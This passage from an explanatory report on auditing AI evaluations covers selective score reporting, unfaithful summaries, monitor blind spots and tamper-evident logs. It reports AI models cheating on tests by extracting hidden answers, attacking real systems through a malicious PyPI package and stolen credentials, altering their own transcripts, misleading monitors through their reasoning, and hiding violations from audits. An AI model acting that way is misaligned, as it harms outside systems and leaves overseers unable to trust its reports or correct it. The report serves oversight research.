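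If the evaluator runs the evaluation ten times and publishes only the highest score, that score will usually be too high. The largest of ten values from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the published score will be about 3.1 points too high on average. The average overstatement is 1.1 points for the better of two runs and 4.5 points for the best of fifty. A rival model with the same true ability, tested once, would appear about 3 points worse.

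The published evaluation may have no flaws of its own. Its transcripts could all survive, and an auditor who recomputed the score from them would get the same 65%. The fault is that nobody reported the other nine evaluations. An auditor can discover this without any transcripts by checking a run register, which would list ten launches of the same test, on the same model with the same settings, although only one score was published.

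If the other nine scores survive, the auditor can average all ten, which gives a much more precise estimate than any single evaluation. If only the launches are on record, the auditor could subtract 3.1 points, but this correction is crude because the best of ten overstates the true rate by 1 to 5.6 points in about 95% of cases. The register may also show that the evaluator fixed a fault in the harness after the ninth attempt. The tenth score could then be the only valid one, and no correction would be needed.

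### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models. Visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength and predicts the winner from the difference between two strengths. According to the paper, the site let a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they liked best. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period for which the researchers had data.

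The paper argues that this policy inflates the rankings of the companies that use it, because it violates the Bradley–Terry method's assumption that scores come from unbiased sampling. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, which resembles chess ratings, a model with a 100-point advantage would win about 64% of its comparisons, excluding ties. The researchers also placed several private variants on the real site and found that even a few led to large gains. They conclude that a company can gain an advantage in the rankings even if its variants are identical or differ only slightly.

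Most of this 100-point advantage probably comes from real differences in how much voters like the variants, not from luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, chance would give a score a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of ten identical variants would gain only about 10 points. A gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants (100 ÷ 1.54). With fewer votes, luck would matter more.

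Defenders of private testing can therefore reasonably argue that if a company builds ten versions and releases the one people prefer in testing, the public gets a better product and most of the higher score is deserved. Companies test variants of other products in the same way. The argument depends on the company releasing the version that earned the score, and its deployment record should show whether it did.

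The argument is weaker as a defence of the ranking. Some of the winner's margin is still luck, and a company that can test ten variants has an advantage over an equally good competitor that can test only one. Repeated testing also lets a company learn what the site's voters like, such as a certain tone or length of answer, which may have little to do with how well the model works elsewhere. The site could remove the luck by scoring the chosen variant only on votes cast after the company chose it, but the company would still benefit from having learned what voters prefer.

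For that, readers would need to know how many variants each company had tried. The site could publish a register of private tests with the company, date and number of votes for each variant, without publishing any conversations. It could list unreleased models under codenames to protect the companies' plans.

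## When do scores and summaries misdescribe the runs?

An evaluator can report every run and still describe some of them wrongly. Few people have time to read transcripts, so most decisions rest on summaries, such as scores or written accounts, and each kind of summary leaves out part of what happened. Suppose a model passed the hidden-password test because it found the password in a file that the designers had left open by mistake. The table shows how four kinds of summary might describe that run.

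| Kind of summary | How it might describe the run | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "1" | How the model got the password |
| Category label | "Solved, no cheating" | The actions behind the label, and who or what chose it |
| Account written by a model | "The agent searched the server, found the password in a file and submitted it" | The exact commands, and whether the designers meant the file to be open |
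| Incident report | "One task had an exposed file, which the model took to be part of the challenge" | Most of the evidence, including the evidence for what the model took the file to be |

An auditor who doubts one of these descriptions can check it against the transcript, if there is one. Without the transcript, no one can correct a mistake, and later work tends to repeat it. If a classifier mislabels a run and an engineer later counts the labels for an incident report, the report will be wrong even though the engineer counted correctly.

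### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same runs. Each result was an estimate of the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not measure how long the model itself runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR fits a curve to the results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

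METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
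|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given, since the estimate is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose, for example, that the model makes ten attempts at tasks that would take a person 16 hours. It passes two honestly, fails three honestly, and cheats in the other five, which the harness scores as passes. Its success rate is 20% (2 out of 10) if the cheating runs count as failures, 40% (2 out of 5) if they are excluded, and 70% (7 out of 10) if they count as successes. The 50% horizon would therefore probably be below 16 hours under the first two treatments and above it under the third.

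An auditor with only the final scores could not calculate all three rates. If the log contained the harness's original scores, it would have seven passes and three failures, which gives only the 70% rate. If the evaluator had overwritten them with corrected scores, it would have two passes and eight failures, which gives only the 20% rate. The auditor couldn't calculate the 40% rate from either log, because neither identifies the runs to leave out. A log with the original scores and a separate flag for cheating would be enough to calculate all three, but the auditor would need the transcripts to check the flags.

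There is a reasonable argument for each treatment except perhaps counting cheating as success, which mostly measures how good the model is at beating the test. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure whether the model can do the work, although it underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Leaving the runs out would be fair if the model cheated at random, but it may cheat most on tasks it can't solve, and then the remaining runs make it look better than it is. Excluding the runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

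METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. An auditor who found only "11.3 hours" in a results table could not tell from it that METR doubted the figure, or that treating the same runs differently gave one about 24 times as high.

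### Anthropic's two accounts of the same runs

An incident report can describe events accurately but explain them badly. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic called the three incidents it had found in its cybersecurity tests "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. A month later, Anthropic wrote that it did not regard the incidents as "operational issues alone". In September, after a longer study of the transcripts, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

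Anthropic is most concerned about the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to reach its target. The package was on PyPI, the public registry where most Python users get their software. The model spent hundreds of steps looking for an email address and phone number to register with, and tried to get money to pay for the number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its recorded reasoning mostly described these actions as taking place on a simulated internet.

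To test this reasoning, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run separately. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The comparison probably exaggerates the model's bias, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output was real, but nobody asked the model during the run. The model also had some reason to doubt what it saw, since its instructions stated that it had no internet access.

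Anthropic got stronger evidence by replaying the run with small changes. It restarted the model just before it committed to the PyPI plan and edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The share of replies that acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, as it did without the edit. If the model had acted only because it thought the systems were fake, the extra evidence should have stopped it more often. The model gave up its original route completely only when the output included a line explicitly identifying the host as being on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

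Anthropic also paused the run at many points to ask the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged that it might be in 13% of its ordinary answers, and in 27% when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that operators would not read. Analysis of the model's internal activity gave hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers these inconclusive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and now attributes the model's behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

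The September report also undermined a hopeful suggestion from July. Anthropic had reported then that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real, and had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The model did stop in the original run, but a reader of the July report could easily have mistaken that lucky outcome for its usual behaviour.

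The July report's main claims about what the models did have held up much better than its claims about what they believed. An auditor who has only an incident report should probably give more weight to the actions it describes than to the motives. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts at the end of July, it could not have run the replays, and its first explanation might still stand. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can now test the second explanation too.

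A company whose model is being evaluated can also influence the report's wording. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on non-public information.

### AI models as readers and monitors

In their investigation at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, though that model had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that the proposal was malicious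 and deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second review, another analysis agent replied that the first review may have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

The analysis agents also made simpler mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Searches could also miss a lot. At one stage, the researchers tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the transcripts they then had, and succeeded with three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail and traced six, so the first search had missed at least half of the messages it could have traced.

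Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. Checking its work with a second copy of the model would help with careless errors, but the second copy would probably share any bias the first one has.

As further checks, the researchers read selected passages themselves, including some chosen at random. They also had the model search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as tampering with records or deceiving people. For each relevant entry, the model explained what was happening and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5 against a rubric. Analysis agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest.

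The researchers measured the error in their estimated times for the agents' actions by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimating each from the times around it. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The test mostly covered parts of the transcripts with many known times, and the method is probably less accurate elsewhere.

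Anthropic found a related weakness in one of its monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for sabotage and unusually reckless actions after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident and would probably have missed the incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the instructions, commands and outputs, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. If an organisation had kept the original alerts but deleted the transcript, the incident that most concerns Anthropic would have looked almost harmless.

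Monitors should sometimes read a model's reasoning. In the internal research model's run, the monitor raised an alert only because the model wrote in its reasoning that it had caused harm. The monitor flagged none of the commands or outputs. An evaluator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning, and have a person read any transcript where the results differ widely.

### How faithful are model-written summaries?

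Few studies directly measure how faithfully models summarise long agent transcripts. The closest evidence concerns summaries that agents write for their own use. When an agent has nearly filled its context window, it can summarise its work so far and continue from the summary instead of the full history, a step called compaction. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tested this with small open models on invented tasks, such as record-keeping and coding. Two AI readers confirmed that 1.2–2.4% of the readable summaries contained a restriction unsupported by the task, and that 0.1–1.3% contained an unsupported permission. In one example, an agent's summary turned a rejection into a general requirement for approval. The readers saw only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

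The paper also cites OpenAI's figures for two models in training. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's for instructions to hide failures and invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI says it lowered the rate in later runs by improving how it graded the models.

These rates are low for a single summary, but a long run may contain many summaries. If 2% of summaries contain an invented rule and a run has ten compactions, the chance of at least one invented rule is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. An auditor should also be careful with logs that keep an agent's summaries but not the history they replaced, because the agent's mistakes would look like facts about the run.

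Compaction may also have influenced Mythos 5's answers about real-world harm. After the first compaction in the PyPI run, the model almost never acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. After the second, it did so in about 40% of answers, and later in about 30%. Anthropic notes these changes but does not explain them. The first summary may have left out evidence that the internet was real.

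*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) measured faithfulness more broadly, but for conversations rather than agent runs. Reasoning models wrote more complete summaries than similar models without extended reasoning, but not more faithful ones. GPT-5 scored 96.4% for faithfulness, which was not meaningfully better than the older GPT-4o. One large Qwen3 model scored 93.9% with extended reasoning and 95.3% without it. If a score of 96.4% meant that each statement had a 96.4% chance of being faithful, and errors were independent, a summary with 20 statements would have only a 48% chance of containing no errors. Agent transcripts are often much longer than conversations and full of technical output, so summaries of them may well be less faithful.

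### Summaries in place of raw reasoning

When a provider gives evaluators only a summary of the model's reasoning, the summary can omit or misstate part of the original.

Early in the PyPI run, Mythos 5 noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step, it reasoned that uploading a package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, and then decided that the internet was probably simulated. A summary that reported only the final decision would be accurate, but it would omit some of the best evidence that the model had recognised the danger. The absence of a doubt from a reasoning summary is therefore only weak evidence that the model never had one.

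Researchers can lose some of the same detail when they publish. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' raw reasoning and included over 100 excerpts in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 excerpts to protect its intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They put each paraphrase in curly brackets and used a different bracket for parts they were unsure they had understood. They left out one passage because a paraphrase would have given a false sense of precision.

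Model providers could mark uncertain passages in their reasoning summaries in the same way. An auditor should find out whether a file described as "reasoning" contains the original text or a summary, and which model wrote the summary.

### What makes a summary checkable?

The main argument for summaries is that nobody can read millions of transcripts. At one minute each, the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider scan would take one person about 4,000 working years. Wijk and colleagues had only about 1,300 transcripts, but many contained millions of tokens. If they averaged 2 million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years. The researchers used AI to read them, spending roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days. They believe a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI. The AI also found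 evidence that people might never have found, including the transcripts that agents had altered.

This argument supports using summaries much more strongly than it supports trusting them without checks. Before deleting a transcript, an evaluator can take several steps that let others test the summary later.

The most basic precaution is to write a fixed rubric before looking at the results. *CompactionRL* (2026) uses one to judge agents' summaries. Scores run from 0 for an unusable summary to 5 for a nearly perfect one, and the judge must cite evidence from the run for every score, or answer "N/A" if there isn't enough. Small differences in the rubric's wording can change the result a lot. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

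A rubric should also separate actions from interpretations. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) has a model summarise coding runs under four headings: the goal, the parts of the code the agent explored, the edits it made, and its overall path. The model is instructed to describe only visible actions, and not to infer whether the edits were correct or what the agent was thinking. These summaries preserve much more than a pass or fail, and they avoid the kind of claim that Anthropic had to withdraw. However, the model also sees the benchmark's official solution, which could bias its description of an agent that took a different route.

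The evaluator should name the exact model that wrote the summary, keep its full prompt, and record which parts of the transcript it could see. Anthropic ran a classifier on its incidents that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests this may be partly because the classifier is instructed not to block the intended work in such security exercises. Someone who saw only the percentages could easily conclude that the internal research model's run was almost harmless.

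Readers also need the summariser's error rate, which the evaluator can measure by having people independently label a sample of runs. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 1,000 runs for cheating, and the sample shows that it catches 80% of cheating runs but also flags 2% of honest ones. If *p* is the true share of cheating runs, then 0.8*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3.8%, or about 38 runs. The classifier caught about 31 of these, missed about 8, and wrongly flagged about 19 honest runs (figures are rounded). An error rate measured on ordinary runs may not apply to a run like Mythos 5's, in which the model argues convincingly that nothing is wrong, so the sample should include some difficult cases.

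Anthropic has less confidence in the absolute rates from its AI graders than in comparisons between conditions. If a grader misses 30% of harmful actions in both conditions and raises no false alarms, both rates will be too low, but their ratio will still be right. The ratio can be wrong if one condition is harder to grade than the other.

Each claim in a summary should link to the transcript passage that supports it. If the evaluator is going to delete the transcript, the link will stop working, so the summary needs to quote the passage with enough surrounding text to make sense of it. Quotations that support a claim about what happened still can't establish that nothing else happened.

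The evaluator should also keep a random sample of complete transcripts, including runs that nobody flagged. If people reread 200 of them and find a serious error in eight of the summaries, the error rate is about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%, though a sample this size can easily miss rarer errors. Evaluators can also use the sample to investigate questions they didn't anticipate when designing the rubric. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it studied these incidents, so its earlier labels would have been little help in measuring it, but anyone with the old transcripts could check for it.

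## How can a log show that nothing was altered or left out?

An auditor who has only a metadata log needs a reason to believe that nobody edited it after the runs, and cryptography can provide a very good one. A tamper-evident log lets the auditor detect whether somebody altered or removed an existing entry, and the methods for building one are old and require little computation. Showing that the log includes everything that happened is much harder, and requires a record written by somebody other than the log's keeper.

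### A chain of five entries

Ojewale and colleagues protect their audit trail with a hash chain, in which each entry's hash is computed from both the entry and the previous hash. The same data always give the same hash, and with a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of AI agents, traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

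SHA-256 is impractical to compute by hand, so the example below uses a toy hash. It adds the entry's score to the previous hash, multiplies by 7 and keeps the last three digits. Entry 1 has a score of 61 and no previous hash, so its hash is 61 × 7 = 427. Entry 2 has a score of 48, and (427 + 48) × 7 = 3,325, so its hash is 325. Somebody later changes the score in entry 3 from 12 to 72.

| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Score after the change | Hash recomputed after the change |
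|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 427 | 61 | 427 |
| 2 | 48 | 325 | 48 | 325 |
| 3 | 12 | 359 | 72 | 779 |
| 4 | 55 | 898 | 55 | 838 |
| 5 | 40 | 566 | 40 | 146 |

An auditor checks the log by recomputing each hash from the top. If the editor changed only the score, the check fails at entry 3, where the auditor gets 779 and the log still has 359. If the editor also replaced that hash with 779, the check fails at entry 4, where the auditor gets 838 and the log has 898. But if the editor recomputed and replaced the hashes of entries 3, 4 and 5, the whole chain passes. Computing a hash requires no secret, so an editor with a computer can replace the hashes quickly even in a long log.

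However, the rewritten chain ends in 146, while the original ended in 566. An outsider who received 566 when the evaluator wrote entry 5 can see that the log has changed. A hash that an outsider holds for this purpose is often called a checkpoint. It also exposes the deletion of entries at the end of the log. If someone deletes entries 4 and 5, the first three still pass every check, and only someone who holds 566 can tell that the log used to be longer.

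The checkpoint has to be recent. An outsider who had only the hash of entry 2 would find the same value, 325, in both versions of the log and miss the change. If the evaluator sends a checkpoint every hour, a dishonest employee can rewrite at most the last hour's entries without being caught. Each checkpoint is 64 characters long when written out, so the evaluator could send it by email.

### Proving that one entry is present

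To check that an entry belongs to a chain, an auditor needs all the later entries up to the checkpoint, or at least their hashes. This is slow for a large log, and the evaluator may not want to show the auditor the other entries. A Merkle tree solves both problems. The software hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, is left. The evaluator gives the root to an outsider as the checkpoint.

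Suppose the log has eight entries and the evaluator wants to prove that entry 3 is among them. The evaluator hands over entry 3 and three hashes, one each for entry 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4, then with that of the pair 1–2, and then with that of the group 5–8. If the final result equals the root, entry 3 was in the log when the evaluator made the root.

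Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach developed tree structures of this kind for logs in 2009. Their proofs took 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events, according to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same approach to the actions of AI agents.

A Merkle tree also allows a consistency proof, which is another small set of hashes. An outsider who has an old root and a new one can use it to confirm that the new log still contains all the old entries in the same order. The evaluator should state the number of entries with every root, since a proof that one entry is present doesn't show how many others there are.

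### Signatures, timestamps and public logs

A digital signature is a code that someone computes from a file using a secret key and that anyone can check using the matching public key. If the harness signs every entry, outsiders can't forge one without stealing the key. The evaluator has the key and can sign a false entry at any time, so a signature shows who wrote an entry but not whether it is true.

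An intruder who takes over the logging machine also gets the key. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) describes a way to protect entries made before the break-in. After each entry, the machine computes a new key from the old one and destroys the old one. An intruder who arrives at noon finds only the noon key and can't use it to compute the earlier keys needed to forge the morning's entries. This would also help if the intruder were the model under test, but not against an operator who had secretly kept a copy of the first key.

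A trusted timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time. Under the standard RFC 3161, the evaluator sends only the file's hash to an outside service, which adds the time, signs both and sends them back. The timestamp prevents anyone from inventing a log in October and claiming it dates from March. But a dishonest evaluator could obtain timestamps for two versions of a log in March and later show the auditor only the more flattering one.

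A public log makes that harder. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. These logs are Merkle trees, which anyone can read, checking that each new root is consistent with earlier ones. If the operator showed different versions to different people, those people could find out by comparing roots. If an evaluator posted every log's hash to a system like this, the hashes of both versions from March would be public.

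Write-once storage prevents files from being changed or deleted until a set date. It is a useful addition to a hash chain, which lets an auditor detect that an entry is missing but not recover it. The evaluator's own administrators should not be able to lift the restriction.

Several papers from 2026 combine these methods for AI agents. *NovaFabric* seals the record of a whole agent session with a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of events, lets the owner disclose them one at a time, and anchors their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers jointly maintain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* also anchors hashes on a blockchain, and points out that outsiders still have to trust a company that runs the log within its own systems. If an evaluation already has an outside auditor, regularly emailing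 the hashes to the auditor would probably work almost as well as a blockchain. A public ledger is more useful when nobody knows yet who will audit the evaluation, or whether anyone will.

### The hash of a deleted transcript

Suppose an evaluator computes the hash of each transcript when the run ends, adds it to the log, and deletes the transcript 90 days later. If a copy then turns up on a researcher's laptop, an auditor can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the log. A match shows that the copy is identical to the file the evaluator hashed. This is useful if the copy comes from someone with a reason to alter it, such as a former employee in a dispute with the company.

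If no copy of the transcript turns up, the hash is almost useless, because nobody can use it to restore the text or learn what the model did. The hash of a five-megabyte transcript is as long as the hash of a single word, so an auditor can't tell how much text is missing. The transcript may also have been false from the start, since an evaluator can hash an invented file as easily as a real one.

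A mismatch can be hard to interpret because one extra space changes the whole hash. If a researcher saved a genuine transcript in a slightly different format, it would fail the check just as a forgery would. The evaluator can reduce this problem by hashing each message separately and joining the hashes in a Merkle tree. As long as the evaluator keeps the hashes, an auditor can then authenticate a single passage, such as a quotation in an incident report, even if the rest of the transcript is gone.

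Hashing single messages creates a new risk, because someone can guess a short text, hash it and check for a match. There are about 309 million possible passwords of six lowercase letters (26⁶), and a computer testing 100 million a second could try them all in about three seconds. Guessing can sometimes help an auditor. For example, an auditor who had only the hashes of B4's messages in UK AISI's study could have hashed common refusals and looked for matches. But an outsider could use the same method to uncover test answers or people's names.

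Adding a secret random value, called a salt, to each text before hashing it stops outsiders from checking guesses at the text against the hash. A salt of 16 random bytes has 2¹²⁸ possible values, which is too many to try. If each message has its own salt, outsiders also can't tell which messages are identical. The evaluator has to store the salts securely and separately from the log, because without them no one can authenticate a copy that turns up later. A complete transcript is usually too long to guess even without a salt, but adding one takes so little effort that there is no good reason to leave it out.

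### False and missing entries

All of these methods protect an entry only after the software has written it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness writes a false record. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness. In 14 runs they made aider leave out the model's reply, and in 14 others they made it insert a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check.

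Harnesses also omit events when no one interferes with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. When Dai and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.5, 19 of the 28 records lacked tool calls for this reason or a similar one. An auditor who relied on those records would undercount the model's tool calls and could not detect the error. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

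Better cryptography can't show that nothing was left out of a log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. Suppose an evaluator claims that no run attacked a system outside the test. In the first history, the claim is true. In the second, one run did attack such a system, and the evaluator left it out of the log. The log, signatures and checkpoints are identical in both, so an auditor who has nothing else must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

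The proof assumes that the organisation under audit may leave out actions but never invents them, and that independent parties accurately record whatever passes through their systems. Neither is always true, but relaxing them would only make the auditor's task harder, so the negative result would still hold.

Such a claim is much easier to contradict than to support, because one authenticated record of an attack would contradict it even if most of the other records were missing. The auditor must still establish who was responsible. In an example that Zhao constructed for teaching, a company's AI agent keeps a signed log of the emails it sends. The log lists three emails with attachments, and every signature is valid, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or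 a person may have used the same account. Until another record identifies the sender, the auditor can report the discrepancy but can't blame the agent.

### Making omissions visible

An evaluator can make missing runs easier to notice by numbering every run before it starts. A system separate from the harness issues the numbers in order, enters them in the run register, and sends the register's latest hash to an outsider. If the register reaches 1,000 and only 997 runs have results, the auditor knows which three to ask about. The evaluator can't discard a bad first attempt without leaving a gap in the results.

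Someone could still launch a run without a number. To prevent this, the system that issues the numbers could also issue the temporary key that the harness needs to call the model. A run without a number then couldn't reach the model through the usual route, but someone with another account or a private copy of the model could still avoid the register.

An independent second record can also reveal what is missing within a run. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness, at the two points every run must pass through, which are calls to the model and actions on the test machine. They then checked the ledger and the harness's record against each other to find anything the harness had left out or invented. On runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed before the runs, they detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. In another test, with records in five formats,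 they detected 109 of 115.

Readers who had only the harness's record did much worse on a similar set of alterations. One AI model detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. This is good evidence that adding a second record helps more than reading one record more carefully. However, by the rule of three, finding no false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. The researchers altered only the harness's record, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a dishonest evaluator could also edit the ledger.

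Evaluators will probably have to build such a ledger themselves. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it. They had an AI model read the source code, and a second model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit.

An auditor could use a ledger to find missing messages even if it does not contain the transcript. If the harness and the ledger both hash each message with the same salt, a message that only one of them recorded will leave a hash with no match. The hash would not reveal what the message contained. Two records count as independent only if no single person can change both. If one administrator controls the harness log and the firewall log, agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement between the evaluator's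 records and the model provider's.

*Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an early draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, would have every participant in an exchange write its own audit records and pass along shared information that lets auditors connect the records. The draft makes logging by an independent third party optional.

A model provider could send a signed receipt with each reply, containing the time, the model version, a running number for that customer, and salted hashes of the request and the reply. The signature would prevent the evaluator from forging a receipt and the provider from later denying that it sent one. If the evaluator handed over receipts 1 to 40 and 42 to 60, the auditor would know that number 41 was missing. The auditor could also ask the provider for the latest number to learn whether any were missing from the end. Receipts would work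 even under zero data retention, because the provider would not need to store any content. But when a developer tests its own model on its own machines, the evaluator and the provider are the same company, so receipts add little unless the company sends them to an outsider as it issues them.

The model under test can also tamper with records, as OpenAI's agents did when they altered some of their own transcripts. The software that writes the log should therefore run outside the sandbox and allow new entries but no changes to old ones. The model should have no password or key to the log. It could still disguise its commands before they reach the log, so the log should record the programs that ran and the connections they opened, as well as the commands the model typed.

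### More audits can mean better concealment

Better logs and more frequent audits may change how the people or AI systems under audit behave. Gans and Holden (2026) study this with a mathematical model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. In the model, an AI agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it, for example by rewriting its command history. The agent knows how likely an audit is, and hiding a violation reduces its payoff. The provider commits in advance to choosing at random how to evaluate the agent, and sets the penalties and the agent's training objective.

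More frequent audits deter some agents from breaking the rules. The agents that still break them hide it better, so the chance of catching one of these can fall. In an example with invented numbers, half the agents gain 2 points from a violation and the other half gain 6. An agent that is caught loses 10 points. An audit always catches an open violation, but an agent can give up 2 points to hide a violation so well that an audit catches it only 20% of the time.

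| | Audits of 10% of runs | Audits of 40% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Expected cost of a hidden violation | 2 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.2 | 2 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 |
| Agents that gain 2 | Break the rules openly | Follow the rules |
| Agents that gain 6 | Break the rules openly | Break the rules and hide it |
| Chance of catching a violation | 10% | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% |

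With 100 agents of each kind, the additional audits reduce violations from 200 to 100, but reduce detections from about 20 to about 8. An auditor who saw only the detected cases would conclude that violations had fallen by 60%, when they had fallen by half. In a worse case, violations could stay the same while detections fell.

Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every agent if three conditions hold. Evidence of the violation must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must be unable to learn before it acts whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to impose a penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward. In the example, auditing 10% of runs would deter even the agents that gain 6 points if the penalty were above 200 points, because an agent that hid a violation would then expect to lose more than 2 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 6 points. But if such an agent could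 erase all the evidence by giving up 2 points, it would still gain 4 points overall, no matter how large the penalty or how frequent the audits.

When evidence can be erased that easily, the remaining options are to make violations harder to hide or less rewarding. For example, the provider could give some credit for stopping when the agent can't solve a task legitimately. The paper argues that the lack of such credit contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents got no credit for stopping, and the disqualification they expected could take away at most the credit for the task, so they had nothing to lose by trying an unauthorised route. The evidence of the main violation survived their attempts to alter it.

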